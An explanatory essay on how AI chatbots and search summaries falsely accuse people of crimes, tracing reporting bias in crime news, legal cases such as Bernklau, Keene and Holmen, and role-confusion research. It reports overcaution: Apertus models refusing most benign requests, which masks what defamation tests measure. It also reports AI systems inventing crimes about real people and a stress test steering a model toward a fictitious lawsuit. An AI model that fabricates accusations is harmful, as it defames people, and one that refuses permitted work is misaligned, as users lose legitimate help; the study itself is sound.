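The center campaigns for bond reform, and people accused while on bond are not typical of all suspects. The study also counted articles without checking whether the Chronicle followed up on each arrest. A proper count would sample arrest stories and check how many were followed by a story about a dismissal, acquittal or exoneration. No good count of this kind has come to light, so the claim that newspapers rarely report outcomes rests mainly on what editors say about their own practice.

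A few cases can take up much of newspapers' court coverage. About 29% of the stories in Dailey and Wenger's sample dealt with the court system, but at the Flint Journal, eight of the 11 court stories were about one murder trial. *News media representations of women who kill their newly born children* found a similar concentration in 331 newspaper articles. One notorious case in Graz, Austria, accounted for 226 of them, and 167 of those covered the trial. Only 17 of the 105 articles about the other cases covered a trial, although some of those cases may never have reached one.

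### How readers judge a suspect

Crime reporters use phrases such as "allegedly" and "police said" to show that an accusation is unproven. *Modeling Subjective Assessments of Guilt in Newspaper Crime Narratives* (Kreiss, Wang and Potts, 2020) is a study of how readers respond to stories written this way. Its dataset, SuspectGuilt, contains 1,821 short reports from the local news site Patch, chosen because they used several words like "suspect", "alleged" and "arrest". At least five readers rated how likely the main suspect was to be guilty for nearly every story, and how strongly the author seemed to believe in the suspect's guilt for most. Readers then highlighted the words that led them to each answer.

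Readers' own ratings leaned towards guilt, with few rating a suspect very unlikely to be guilty, whereas their ratings of the author's belief clustered around the middle of the scale. In an earlier experiment, Kreiss and two other researchers found that hedges such as "allegedly" changed what readers thought the author believed, but not what they believed themselves. The highlighting in SuspectGuilt fits that result, because readers marked hedges more often when explaining the author's view. A careful reporter can therefore avoid asserting that a suspect is guilty and still leave readers believing that the suspect is.

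The study didn't check how the cases ended, so it can't show that the readers were wrong. Many of the suspects may well have been guilty. The readers also saw only the story, as most readers of local crime news do.

Kreiss and colleagues also trained versions of BERT, one of the small models that Shwartz and Choi tested, to predict the ratings. The best version predicted readers' own judgements with about a fifth less squared error than always guessing the average. Words that readers highlighted unusually often, including forms of "allege", mostly raised the predicted ratings. Such words appear mainly in stories about crime, so a model could learn to associate them with guilt, even though reporters use them to express doubt.

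### What silence means

People rarely write that someone has never faced a criminal charge, and when they do, it is usually because somebody suspected that person. "She was never charged" suggests that charges were possible and puts her name next to a crime. For everyone else, innocence normally goes unmentioned, but so do crimes that nobody discovered and dismissed charges that no newspaper followed up.

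Database designers have two standard ways of interpreting a missing fact. Under the closed-world assumption, which the computer scientist Raymond Reiter described in 1978, anything absent from the record is false. For example, if an airline's timetable lists no flight from Oslo to Lima on Tuesday, there isn't one. Under the open-world assumption, anything absent is unknown. If a scientist's entry in Wikidata, a free online database, lists no children, the scientist may still have some.

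Neither assumption works well for an arrest story with no follow-up. Under the closed-world assumption, a conviction, acquittal or dropped charge that wasn't reported didn't happen, so the case must still be open, even if the arrest was 20 years ago. The open-world assumption allows every outcome but doesn't indicate which is likely. To do better, a learner needs an estimate of how often newspapers report each outcome.

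How much a reader can infer from a missing follow-up story depends on how often the newspaper reports each outcome. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a newspaper reports the arrests of 1,000 people, half of whom are convicted. It later reports 10% of the convictions and 2% of the dismissals and acquittals. That leaves 450 convicted people and 490 others with an arrest story and no follow-up. The chance that someone in this group was convicted is 450 ÷ 940, or 48%, which is close to the original 50%. If the newspaper reported 95% of convictions instead, only 25 convicted people would have no follow-up, and the chance would fall to about 5%.

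Reported outcomes could mislead a language model more than the absence of unreported ones. In the first version of the example, the newspaper reports 50 convictions and 10 dismissals or acquittals, so convictions make up 83% of the reported outcomes, although the true share is half. A model that learned these proportions in pretraining would usually choose a conviction if it had to complete an arrest story. This is reporting bias in the strict sense, and it could turn a true report of an arrest into a false claim about a conviction. The size of the effect depends on how much more often newspapers report convictions than dismissals, which is part of what the missing count would measure.

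One possible remedy is to write down the missing negative statements, but there are far too many, since no one has done most of the things a person could do. In *Enriching Knowledge Bases with Interesting Negative Statements* (2020), Arnaout, Razniewski and Weikum proposed a way to choose the useful ones. Their method finds people similar to the person being described, lists facts that many of them share and this person lacks, and ranks the results. For Stephen Hawking, it can produce the statement that he did not win the Nobel Prize in Physics, because many comparable physicists did. The method has to assume that the records of similar people are fairly complete, since otherwise a fact may be missing only because nobody entered it.

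That assumption is reasonable for major prizes, whose winners are public, but much less so for criminal cases. The method would also rarely generate "has never been convicted" for an ordinary teacher, because most other teachers have no conviction either. It would generate the statement for someone whose peers had mostly been convicted. People write in a similar way, mentioning negative facts that someone might find surprising. Adding such sentences to a corpus might not be enough to correct a model's false beliefs, because a model trained on a denial doesn't necessarily learn that the claim is false.

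### One page or thousands

A lack of reports is stronger evidence about a famous person than about an obscure one. If a court had convicted a well-known senator of fraud, many people would have written about it, so a search that finds nothing is good evidence that it didn't happen. The closed-world assumption is nearly right in this case. A plumber's conviction for the same offence might leave no public text at all, so finding nothing leaves the estimate close to the base rate, which is low.

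A single accusation also affects the plumber's written record more than the senator's. If 5,000 pages mention the senator and 50 of them concern an arrest, the other 99% describe votes, speeches and elections. Some of the 50 probably report how the case ended, and an encyclopedia entry may summarise it. If the only page that mentions the plumber reports an arrest, all the public text about the plumber is about that arrest. Poynter points out that a short crime item can be a news organisation's only mention of a case.

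Heavy coverage doesn't remove the skew entirely. In April 2008 Texas authorities began removing hundreds of children from a polygamist sect, and in late May a court ordered their return. Over two days each, the removal received 7% of American news coverage and the ruling received 2.9%, according to *Follow-Up Failure in Texas* (Heimlich, 2008). This is only one case, and an unusually prominent one, and someone who looked for the ruling would have had no trouble finding it.

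Obscurity gives the plumber some protection. A model may not retain a name that appears once in trillions of tokens, and if it invents something when asked about the plumber, the arrest story may not be the cause. The page matters more when a system uses retrieval, meaning that it searches for documents when asked a question and answers from them. The system would find the arrest story and nothing else, as would an employer who searched for the plumber's name. It would be accurate if it reported only that police had arrested the plumber, but it would make a false attribution if it added that the plumber had committed the crime.

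### Taking old stories down

Some newsrooms now remove or hide old crime stories. Columbia Journalism Review's *Into Oblivion* (2021) describes several of these programmes. Cleveland.com began accepting requests in 2018 to remove reports of minor past crimes, and later received $200,000 from Google to develop software that would find such stories without a request. The Boston Globe launched its Fresh Start programme in January 2021. By September it had considered about 75 requests and acted on about half, often by removing the person's name or hiding the story from search engines. One successful applicant had been charged about ten years earlier with kicking the door of a cash machine, and prosecutors had dropped the charge. The managing editor of the Bangor Daily News in Maine, which has a similar programme, said most requests concerned old court or crime stories in which the paper had reported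 an arrest and apparently never followed up.

The practice has continued to spread. Jefferson Public Radio's *The Oregonian establishes 'clean slate' policy* (2025) covers a newer programme in Oregon. But many newsrooms started with very informal arrangements. Dwyer's *A streamlined unpublishing process is as important as thoughtful policy* reports on a 2017 survey of 109 editors, only four of whom had a formal system for recording requests. Schmidt's *Unprepared for unpublishing* (2019) reports that 80% of the outlets surveyed had a policy, but almost half of the policies were unwritten. Only 2% of the policies were available outside the newsroom, and people who don't know they can ask are unlikely to benefit.

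The law puts more pressure on newspapers in Europe than in the United States. In 2021 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that the Belgian newspaper Le Soir had to replace a doctor's name with an X in its online report of a fatal drunk-driving accident. He had been convicted, but a Belgian court had later cleared his record. Nieman Lab's *Tell-all crime reporting is a peculiarly American practice* (2021) notes that reporters in some European countries have also long treated wrongdoers with more restraint. In the United States, New Hampshire lawmakers did not pass a bill that would have required news organisations to report the outcomes of cases. Some American courts deny a legal protection against libel claims to articles that report a charge but omit its later dismissal, according to The Volokh Conspiracy, a law blog. That gives reporters a reason to check the outcome before writing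 about an old case, but it doesn't clearly require them to update a story that was accurate when they published it.

Removing a story doesn't add the missing outcome, but if it was the only page about someone, having no page is probably an improvement. However, a page hidden from search engines is still online, where a program that collects training text may find it. In *Into Oblivion*, Dwyer warns editors that even a story deleted from the newspaper's site can survive in scanned print pages, in other companies' apps and in the news database LexisNexis.

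## Whom have AI systems falsely accused, and how often does it happen?

Most of the people in the best-documented cases had some real connection with a crime. One reported on trials, another helped the FBI and a third exposed bribery, so their names appear near other people's crimes in accurate text about them. Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no public profile, had no such connection. The origin of the accusations against Robby Starbuck, an American activist, is disputed. Reporting bias may have contributed differently to each case, and perhaps not at all to some.

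### People whose names were already near a crime

Martin Bernklau reported on court cases in and around Tübingen, in southern Germany, for decades. In 2024 he typed his name and town into Copilot, Microsoft's chatbot, to see how people had received his articles. In two answers recounted in a video report on the platform alugha, Copilot described a 54-year-old Martin Bernklau charged with abusing children and a 37-year-old drug addict, escapee and hostage-taker of the same name. The crimes were those of defendants whose cases Bernklau had covered, according to heise online's *Copilot turns a court reporter into a child molester*. Copilot also gave out his address and telephone number and, on request, directions there.

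This is role confusion, a false attribution that gives a person another participant's part in a real event. The ages suggest that Copilot attached Bernklau's name to at least two different defendants. Bernklau thinks his own court reports caused the error, and Nieman Lab's *A courts reporter wrote about a few trials* (2024) offers the same explanation. This is plausible, but nobody outside Microsoft could check what Copilot had drawn on. The sources Copilot cited don't explain the error. According to The Decoder's *Microsoft's Copilot falsely accuses court reporter of crimes he covered*, they included videos about the Nuremberg trials and of a footballer singing the German national anthem, and only the fourth linked video was related to Bernklau.

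Bernklau filed a criminal complaint, but the authorities rejected it because no real person had written the answers. Bavaria's data protection office then contacted Microsoft, and the accusations disappeared, but they returned a few days later. By September 2024, Microsoft had set up a fixed reply to questions about him, which explained the error and stated that he was innocent.

Google's search engine allegedly attributed to James Keene a much more serious criminal past than the one he has. Reason's *Federal Court Allows Libel-by-AI Claim* (2026) quotes the ruling in his case. Keene pleaded guilty to a drug conspiracy in 1997 and received a ten-year sentence. In exchange for a pardon, he served as a prison informant, helping the FBI gather evidence against Larry Hall, a suspected serial killer. Keene later had his conviction expunged and wrote a memoir, which became the Apple TV series *Black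 Bird*.

Keene alleges that four of Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries that appear above search results, made false statements about him in May and June 2025. Three of them stated that he was serving life without parole. One gave his crime as the murders of three women, and another placed him in prison at Butner, North Carolina. Hall is serving a life sentence there, so this too looks like role confusion. The searches, "Jimmy Keene net worth" and "Is Jimmy Keene still alive", don't mention crime, so their wording doesn't explain the answers. Each summary cited a Wikipedia page that, according to Keene, did not contain the false statement. Retrieval didn't prevent the errors, and the citations probably made them more convincing.

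Keene complained three times, and he says that Google apologised each time and blamed its AI. In court, Google argued that its summaries carry a warning that they may include mistakes, and that users could have checked the linked page. On 14 September 2026 a federal judge in Illinois allowed Keene's claim to proceed on the three life-sentence statements, but not on the fourth statement, that Keene "was convicted of drug trafficking", which is close to the truth. The parties dispute whether the warning appeared, and the judge left that question for later. He reasoned that an ordinary person who searches for someone's net worth "is seeking factual information, not AI work product" and would have no reason to check.

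Keene filed an amended complaint on 14 October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026), a report from a small legal news site, he alleges that the Butner claim appeared again in June 2026. He also alleges that in September one Overview described him as a "former drug-dealing kingpin" and another said he had been convicted of a weapons conspiracy. Keene says he never sold guns and never faced a weapons charge. If he is right, the September errors are of a different kind, because they exaggerate his own conviction instead of attributing Hall's to him. Google had not responded to the amended complaint by mid-October, and no court has decided whether any of Keene's allegations are true.

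Brian Hood's case is the oldest. In the 2000s Hood worked for Note Printing Australia, a subsidiary of the country's central bank, and reported that people were bribing foreign officials to win contracts to print banknotes. Prosecutors never charged him. By 2023 he was the mayor of a shire near Melbourne, and members of the public told him that ChatGPT was describing him as someone who had gone to prison for the bribery. In March 2023 his lawyers threatened OpenAI with what would have been the first defamation suit over ChatGPT, but he dropped the plan the following year. Whistleblowers seem especially exposed to this kind of error because a more important disclosure leads to more articles that mention them alongside the crime.

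The same thing can happen to companies. In Germany, Google's autocomplete suggested adding the word "scam" to searches for the publisher Verlagshaus24. People who ran that search got an AI Overview saying that the firm was known for dubious practices. According to *Google found responsible for AI generated search results*, a court found that the system had confused the publisher and its subsidiary with other companies suspected of fraud, and ordered Google to remove the statements. Google challenged the decision, as MediaPost's *Google Challenges Court Ruling Of False AI-Generated Claims* (2026) reports. Unlike in Keene's case, the search already contained the accusation, which may have steered the system towards pages about fraud.

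### A man with almost no public record

Arve Hjalmar Holmen, who lives in Norway, had never held public office, attracted press attention or been accused of a crime when he asked ChatGPT who he was. The response was a fabricated account in which he had murdered two of his sons, aged 7 and 10, and tried to murder his third. In this account, the two boys' bodies were found in a pond near their home in Trondheim in December 2020, the case shocked the nation, and Holmen was serving 21 years in prison.

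noyb (2025), a privacy organisation in Vienna, filed a complaint on his behalf with the Norwegian data protection authority in March 2025. It points out that parts of the answer were right. Holmen does have three sons and does come from Trondheim, and the gap between the ages in the story was close to a real one in his family. ChatGPT may have had some information about him, perhaps from a web page or from something he had typed earlier. It may also have guessed. Trondheim is one of Norway's largest cities and three children is a common number, so a made-up story about a Norwegian father would sometimes match by chance. The complaint doesn't settle which of these happened.

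Role confusion is an unlikely explanation, since Holmen had no known part in any crime. The simplest explanation is that ChatGPT had to answer a question about an unfamiliar name and produced what usually follows such a question. Reporting bias could have influenced that guess. When a text gives an ordinary Norwegian's full name and explains who he is, it is often because something terrible has happened.

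A single answer can't confirm this hypothesis. ChatGPT may have invented careers as footballers or professors for thousands of other unknown people without any of them complaining. The one answer quoted in the complaint also doesn't show that the model believed the story, in the sense of asserting it consistently. Asked again, it might have produced a different crime or none.

Holmen contacted OpenAI and got a standard reply. noyb asked the authority to make OpenAI delete the output and fine-tune the model, and suggested a fine. It also argued that Norway should handle the case because OpenAI's Dublin office had no real control over the model. That argument apparently failed, since the Irish Data Protection Commission had taken over as lead authority by the end of June 2025. noyb's case page still listed the case as pending in late November 2026, 20 months after filing. heise online's *ChatGPT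 turns man into murderer* notes that ChatGPT no longer produces the story, a change noyb attributes to ChatGPT's new ability to search the web.

### Accusations of disputed origin

Robby Starbuck campaigns against corporate diversity programmes and appears in a lot of text. In *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2026), Adams, the Delaware judge hearing his defamation suit, lists 22 statements that Starbuck says Google's AI made about him between 14 August and 17 October 2025. Nine concern sexual misconduct, including the rape of a minor. Four place him at the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. According to others, he was convicted of assault in 2001, stalked an ex-wife who doesn't exist, or shot a man in the leg. Starbuck says that they are all false and that the AI made up the sources it cited. Google doesn't argue that any of the statements are true.

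Starbuck argues that Google built the system to damage people whose politics its executives dislike. His evidence includes an AI-generated confession to a "deliberate, engineered bias". This is weak evidence, because a chatbot that produces false accusations can also produce a false confession, and it would not normally have information about its developers' motives. Google argues that manipulative prompts produced the confession. The ruling lists the AI's statements without the prompts that led to them, so outsiders can't tell how far the prompts invited accusations.

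The Capitol claims may have come from accurate news reports about an earlier lawsuit. About six months before he sued Google, Starbuck sued Meta because its chatbot had falsely placed him at the same attack, and they later settled. Reports of that suit mentioned him alongside the Capitol attack months before the first of the Google statements on Adams's list. Google's system could have misread them, just as Copilot may have misread Bernklau's court reports. Nobody has shown that this happened, and it wouldn't explain the claims about the shooting or the ex-wife. Those look more like inventions, and the accusations changed from one day to the next.

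Starbuck first complained publicly about Google's AI in December 2023, when Bard, its chatbot at the time, linked him to a white supremacist. A Google employee corresponded with him but wrote two months later that she had been unable to help. The Bard statements are background to the suit, though Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) presents them as its subject. All 22 statements at issue date from after Google had merged Bard into Gemini, and after Starbuck had sent two letters to Google's legal department, on 31 July and 12 August 2025. The timing of the letters matters because both sides treat him, for now, as a public figure, so he must prove "actual malice", meaning that the people responsible at Google knew the statements were false or recklessly disregarded whether they were.

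On 24 July 2026 Adams refused to dismiss the case. At this stage a Delaware judge has to accept the plaintiff's factual claims and ask only whether the plaintiff could possibly win, so Adams did not decide whether Starbuck is right. Adams applied the same test to the number of people who saw the statements. Starbuck alleges that 2,843,917 users received false information about him, a figure that also came from Google's AI. Google objected that Starbuck was relying on a count from a system he called a habitual source of falsehoods. Adams answered that the count might still be correct and left the matter for the next stage, when each side must produce evidence. The more concrete evidence so far is that two people, not named in the complaint, approached Starbuck in 2025 after seeing such claims.

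OpenAI has already won a similar American suit that reached that later stage. The plaintiff, Mark Walters, hosts a radio show about gun rights. In 2023 a journalist asked ChatGPT to summarise a legal document from a dispute between a gun-rights group and the attorney general of Washington state. The summary falsely described a suit against Walters for defrauding the group and embezzling from it. Walters had never worked for the group and had no part in the dispute. In May 2025 a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI, partly because the journalist had seen several warnings, knew from experience that ChatGPT made things up, and could not reasonably have taken the answer as fact. The judges in Keene's and Starbuck's cases declined to follow the Georgia ruling. Adams pointed out that the ruling relied on evidence her court did not yet have, and the judge in Illinois distinguished a basic Google search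 from a request to a chatbot by someone who knew its faults.

### Why counting cases doesn't give a rate

These cases show that AI systems make false accusations and that complaining to the company doesn't reliably stop them, but they don't show how common such accusations are. An error becomes a known case only if someone sees it, recognises it as false, complains, and finds a journalist, lawyer or regulator who takes an interest. Bernklau and Holmen found the errors about them by asking about themselves. Hood learned of his from other people, and some of Keene's relatives and friends saw the answers about him. If an AI system falsely describes someone as a thief to a landlord or employer, that person may never find out.

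The list of cases is therefore subject to reporting bias too. An invented murder conviction is more newsworthy than an invented parking fine, and people with a public profile or experience of the press are better placed to get a story published. Bernklau was a journalist, Hood a mayor and Starbuck an activist with a large following. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm from AI, listed Bernklau's case based on a single news article, and might have had no entry for him without it. Most of the known victims had a real link to a crime, but this doesn't prove that such people are at greater risk, because the irony of a case like that of a court reporter accused of the crimes he covered also makes it more newsworthy.

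A short list of reported cases is compatible with very different rates of false accusation. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people ask AI systems one million questions a day about private individuals, and that one answer in 100,000 falsely accuses someone of a crime. That would be 10 false accusations a day, or more than 3,600 a year. If the press reported one in a thousand of them, the public would hear of about four a year. The public would also hear of about four a year if the rate were ten times lower and the press reported one in a hundred.

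### What current tests measure

AI companies have tested their models on questions about people, but the published results mostly count all kinds of errors together. OpenAI's PersonQA test asks for publicly available facts about people. In April 2025, OpenAI reported hallucination rates on the test of 33% for its o3 model and 48% for the smaller o4-mini, compared with 16% for the older o1. The o3 model's rate was higher than o1's partly because it attempted more answers, and it also got more of them right. The test counts a wrong birthplace the same as an invented conviction, so these figures don't show how many of the errors were accusations. It also leaves out most of the population, because it covers only people about whom facts are publicly available. The models are now well over a year old, and they had no access to web search in the test.

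Testers checked Apertus, a family of open models from Swiss research institutions, for defamation before its release in October 2026. *From Open Text Models to Open Multimodal Reasoners* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes two versions of the test. In one, a two-stage prompt led the model towards a lawsuit that didn't exist, to see whether it would write about the lawsuit as if it were real. In the other, the testers looked for biographies of private people that were accurate enough to identify someone but wrong about that person's life. They ran the tests in English, German, French, Italian and Serbian, with Serbian as the example of a language with relatively little training text.

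The models almost always rejected the imaginary lawsuit, except in Serbian. In the biography test they usually refused to answer, and otherwise added a disclaimer or wrote something that nobody could reasonably connect with a real person. The results varied a lot between languages and between names. Xu and colleagues considered the models better in this respect than other commonly used open models and approved them for release. They don't report percentages or the number of names they tried, so the test can't provide a rate.

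Apertus probably failed in Serbian because the training that teaches a model to challenge a false assumption or decline a request carries over less well to languages with little data. This explanation is simpler than a stronger skew towards crime in Serbian text, because Apertus also did worse in Serbian on questions that took harmful health advice for granted, and refused fewer requests about weapons. If it is right, speakers of languages with little data face a greater risk of false accusations even if their newspapers report no more crime than others.

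The refusals also make it hard to tell what the models had learned about people. The released versions of Apertus refused 81.5% (the smaller model) and 67.6% (the larger one) of a set of requests that mostly sound harmful but aren't, up from 3.6% and 2.9% after the first stage of fine-tuning. A model that refuses this often will pass many defamation tests regardless of what it would otherwise have written. Xu and colleagues also tested versions with the refusal behaviour removed for some other risks, such as weapons, but not for defamation. The developers had also filtered personal information out of the training data, so Apertus may have learned less about private people than other models have, which makes the results a poor guide to models trained without such a filter.

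### How to measure the true rate

To measure the rate, a study would have to start with people instead of complaints. Researchers could draw a random sample from a population register, so most people in it would, like Holmen, have little or no public record. They would then add people from groups that may be at higher risk, such as court reporters, police officers, defence lawyers, witnesses, crime victims and people whose charges prosecutors had dropped. They could still calculate a rate for the whole population because they would know how much they had oversampled each group.

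Participants would have to volunteer, because the researchers would be asking AI systems for damaging claims about real people. This would introduce some bias, since people with a conviction might be less willing to join. The volunteers could help check the answers, but the researchers should also use court records for convictions and charges. Shared names are another difficulty. If a John Smith in Leeds gets an answer about a different John Smith who robbed a bank, the answer is false only if the question specified which man it was about. Each question should therefore include a town or an occupation, much as Bernklau's did.

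The researchers would ask both neutral and leading questions about each person. Neutral questions, such as "Who is this?" and "What is her net worth?", resemble ordinary searches, while a leading question such as "Why did the police arrest her?" assumes an accusation. Repeating each question in different words would distinguish a stable false belief from a one-off invention. Asking every question with and without web search, and in several languages, would show whether a false accusation comes from the model or from the documents it retrieves. The researchers should keep the results for neutral and leading questions separate, because an average would depend mostly on how many of each they asked.

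The sample would have to be large. If a test finds no false accusations in n independent answers, the true rate is probably (with 95% confidence) below about 3 ÷ n. Finding none in 500 answers is therefore compatible with a rate of 0.6%, or 6,000 false accusations a day in the invented example of a million daily questions. Ruling out a rate above one in 100,000 would take about 300,000 answers with no false accusations. An AI system could screen most of the answers and pass possible accusations to a person, as long as people also checked a random sample of the rest.

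A study of false accusations by AI systems would produce two rates. One is the share of people whom a system falsely accuses at least once in answering a fixed set of questions. The other is the share of answers to users' questions about people that contain a false accusation, which depends on whom users ask about and how they phrase their questions. Only the companies that run these systems have records of those answers. A system could falsely accuse very few people and still do a lot of harm if users often asked about those people.

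To test whether reporting bias is responsible, the researchers should record invented honours as well as invented crimes, because the bias would produce too many of both. For people with no public record, they could compare how often a model's answers include a conviction with the conviction rate among people of the same age and country, and do the same for prizes and degrees. They would also need to know what the training text contained about each person and each kind of event. Apertus would be a good model to start with because its training data are public, but its refusals would hide many of the answers unless the researchers used a version that doesn't refuse.

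## How does a name that appears near a crime become the culprit's name?

Martin Bernklau's own court reports may have led Copilot to accuse him. Simon Thorne, a computing lecturer at Cardiff Metropolitan University, explains in Nieman Lab that language models learn which words tend to appear together, so the words most likely to follow Bernklau's name are about the crimes he covered. Thorne gives a similar explanation for the false claim about Mark Walters, whose radio show has much the same aims as the gun-rights group in the lawsuit.

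Thorne did not test this explanation, and it can't be complete. A model that learned only which words appear together would constantly confuse judges with defendants, so something else must also go wrong when a model names a reporter as the culprit. There are several possible causes, and some would operate even if newspapers covered crime exactly as often as it happens.

### Learning the words but not the relation

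Zhang, Li and Wu (2024), in *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models*, taught models facts about invented places, such as that the capital of Andoria is Copperton and that Copperton is famous for its lions. One set of training texts stated each fact plainly, in ten wordings. A second set presented each fact as a puzzle, such as one saying that Copperton is green, two other cities are red and blue, and the capital of Andoria is green. In the puzzles, the right city appeared with the country no more often than the wrong ones did, so a model couldn't identify the capital from co-occurrence.

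After fine-tuning Llama and Gemma models on one set or the other, Zhang and colleagues compared two probabilities:

negation ratio = probability of "Copperton" after "The capital city of Andoria is" ÷ probability of "Copperton" after "The capital city of Andoria is not"

A model that has learned the fact should have a ratio well above 1. Models trained on the plain statements had a ratio close to 1, so they were about as likely to name Copperton whether or not the sentence contained "not". Models trained on the puzzles distinguished the two sentences. They also did much better on questions that required using the fact, as the scores for the smaller Llama model show.

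| Question | Plain statements | Puzzles |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Which animal is Copperton famous for? | 100% | 100% |
| The same, as multiple choice | 58.2% | 98.8% |
| Which city is famous for its lion? | 52.5% | 97.5% |
| Which of two cities' animals runs faster? | 65.0% | 84.0% |
| Which animal is Andoria's capital famous for? | 38.8% | 92.5% |

A Llama model almost nine times as large scored only 42.5% on multiple choice after the plain statements, so size alone didn't solve the problem.

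If models learn from court reports in the same way, they could associate a reporter's name with a conviction without learning who was convicted. But the experiment doesn't show this. The plain statements were all true and mentioned no bystanders. The models also learned from a few repetitive texts during fine-tuning, whereas pretraining usually presents a well-known fact in many different forms.

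Kang and Choi (2023), in *Impact of Co-occurrence on Factual Knowledge of Large Language Models*, tested how well GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, had learned simple facts in pretraining, such as where someone was born. Because its training corpus is public, they could count how many documents contained both the subject and each possible answer. When the choice was limited to suitable answers, always picking the one that appeared with the subject in the most documents was correct about 60% of the time. GPT-J did no better. It gave the birthplace of a man named Tim Mitchell as London, which appeared with his name in 246 documents, instead of Detroit, which appeared with it in 19.

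In 38% of the cases where GPT-J was wrong, its answer appeared with the subject in more documents than the right answer did. For the facts whose subject and answer appeared together least often, the figure was 95%. The 95% is weak evidence by itself, because when the right answer hardly ever appears with the subject, almost any wrong answer will appear with it more often. Stronger evidence is that, for these rare facts, GPT-J's answers appeared in an average of 26% of the documents that mentioned the subject, compared with about 1% for the right answers. Wrong answers picked at random would presumably have appeared in far fewer than 26%. Some of the effect may come from a general preference for common words such as "London", which appears in many documents whatever their subject.

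Newer models still make related mistakes. Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, wrote 2,925 descriptions that each fitted two similar scientists, then added a fact that ruled out one of them. They were testing for mistakes such as answering "Albert Einstein" when the description states that the physicist did not formulate special relativity. When choosing between the two names, the models picked the wrong scientist between 2.5% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) and 37% (DeepSeek V3.2 without reasoning) of the time. Gemini helped write the questions, which may have improved its score.

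Hu and colleagues also asked about the two deciding facts separately. With little reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the wrong scientist 24% of the time, and in 61% of those errors it answered both separate questions correctly. It had evidently learned the facts but did not apply them when choosing. With more reasoning, its error rate fell to 6%. Hu and colleagues attribute such errors to associations that are more frequent in the training text, and they derive a formula in which the odds of a wrong answer rise with that frequency. But the derivation assumes that the details of the question do not change the balance between the two answers, and they could not check the frequencies because they had no access to the training text. The experiment therefore does not show why the model contradicts facts it has learned.

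### Five hundred articles with the same byline

An invented example shows how this could lead to role confusion. Suppose a reporter has written 500 articles about trials, and each contains her byline and the word "convicted". The articles cover 250 convicted defendants, each of whom appears in two. The reporter's name therefore appears with "convicted" in 250 times as many articles as any defendant's name. The reporter never writes that she was not the accused, because no reader would wonder whether she was.

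A model can learn from millions of other articles that the name after "By" belongs to the writer, so it doesn't need each article to say so. But suppose it mistakes the byline for the defendant's name in 1 article out of 100. For a journalist who has written 500 articles, the chance of at least one such mistake is 1 − 0.99^500, or 99.3%, compared with 2% for someone who has written only two. On average, the model would misread five of her articles. It would learn from the other 495 that she is a journalist, but that doesn't contradict the five, since a journalist can also have a conviction. The model should therefore give the right occupation when asked who she is, though it might add a crime, and if asked about her trial, it would draw on the five misread articles. A neural network doesn't count mistakes this way, so the numbers only illustrate how rare mistakes can accumulate when nothing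 in the text corrects them.

A court reporter's byline would appear only on stories about courts even if newspapers covered every kind of event in proportion to how often it happens. Reporting bias makes the problem worse by increasing the number of court reports and by leading writers to leave out the obvious fact that the reporter is not the defendant.

There is some evidence that models represent roles only weakly. Denning, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?*, compared the internal activity of four small models as they processed sentences such as "the lawyer saved the author". In all four, the activity for this sentence was more similar to that for "the author saved the lawyer" than to that for "the author was saved by the lawyer", which has the same meaning as the original. When 117 students rated the similarity of such sentences, they showed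 the opposite pattern. In BERT, one of the four models, some attention heads (the components that relate words to one another) did distinguish who acted from who was acted upon, so the information was present but had little influence on how the model represented the whole sentence.

The largest of these models had 8 billion parameters, and none had been fine-tuned into an assistant. A network can also represent two sentences similarly and still answer questions about them correctly. A direct test of role confusion would train a model on articles like the reporter's and then ask it about her, but nobody seems to have published one.

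### People with little written about them

Most people have written much less than a court reporter and have had much less written about them. Kang and Choi found that models' accuracy fell steadily as the subject and the right answer appeared together in fewer documents, even for facts included in the fine-tuning data. They saw the same pattern in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but had to use counts from GPT-J's corpus because those models' training texts are not public.

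A model that lacks information about someone can still produce a typical answer. Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, completed "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "Pickleball". It had no information about anyone of that name, but text that begins this way usually continues with a sport. Likewise, text that begins "The court convicted Michael Batkin of" continues with a crime.

Reporting bias has its most direct effect here. What a model should conclude about a person depends on two things, how common convictions are among people in general and what it has read about this person in particular:

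odds of a conviction = odds before reading × (chance of reading this about a convicted person ÷ chance of reading this about anyone else)

For a famous person, the part in brackets usually determines the final odds, but for someone the training text never mentions, it equals 1 and the odds stay at their starting value. If that starting value reflects the skew in the training text, it is too high. Over-reporting should therefore do the most harm to people with the least written about them.

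Hu and colleagues' results fit the idea that obscurity is the problem, at least for scientists. They expected that models might prefer the more famous of the two names, but errors were less common when the wrong answer was the more famous one. For GPT-5.2 with more reasoning, the error rate was 8.2% in those cases and 13.5% in the others. The rate fell to 5.1% when at least one of the two scientists was among the most famous 1%. But even the least famous scientists in the test had a Wikipedia page, so the results are little evidence about people who don't have one.

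*The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026) offers a way to extend the test to less famous people. It introduces NameRank, the share of 36 models that show genuine memory of a person or thing when asked about it. Made-up answers count as zero, however fluent. A score of 0.12 means that about four of the 36 models recognised the name, while the rest declined to answer or made something up. Researchers could use these scores to check whether false accusations become more common as recognition falls.

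### Names that only seem familiar

A model can avoid inventing a crime for a stranger if it recognises that the name is unfamiliar. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found that Google's Gemma 2 models have an internal signal of this kind. They used a sparse autoencoder, which separates a network's activity into individual features. They asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs, and sorted the names by whether the models got the facts right. One feature was active almost only for names the model had learned about, such as Michael Jordan, and another for names it hadn't, such as the misspelt "Michael Joordan".

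These features influence the model's answers. When Ferrando and colleagues artificially strengthened the "unknown" feature in the smallest model, it declined to answer almost every question, including one about a well-known basketball player. When they strengthened the "known" feature, the model made up facts about Wilson Brown, a nonexistent player it had previously declined to answer questions about. The features also changed how strongly the parts of the network that look up facts attended to the name. The effects were weaker in the larger Gemma model and in Llama 3.1. The features existed before the models were trained to act as assistants, so fine-tuning seems to have used an existing signal.

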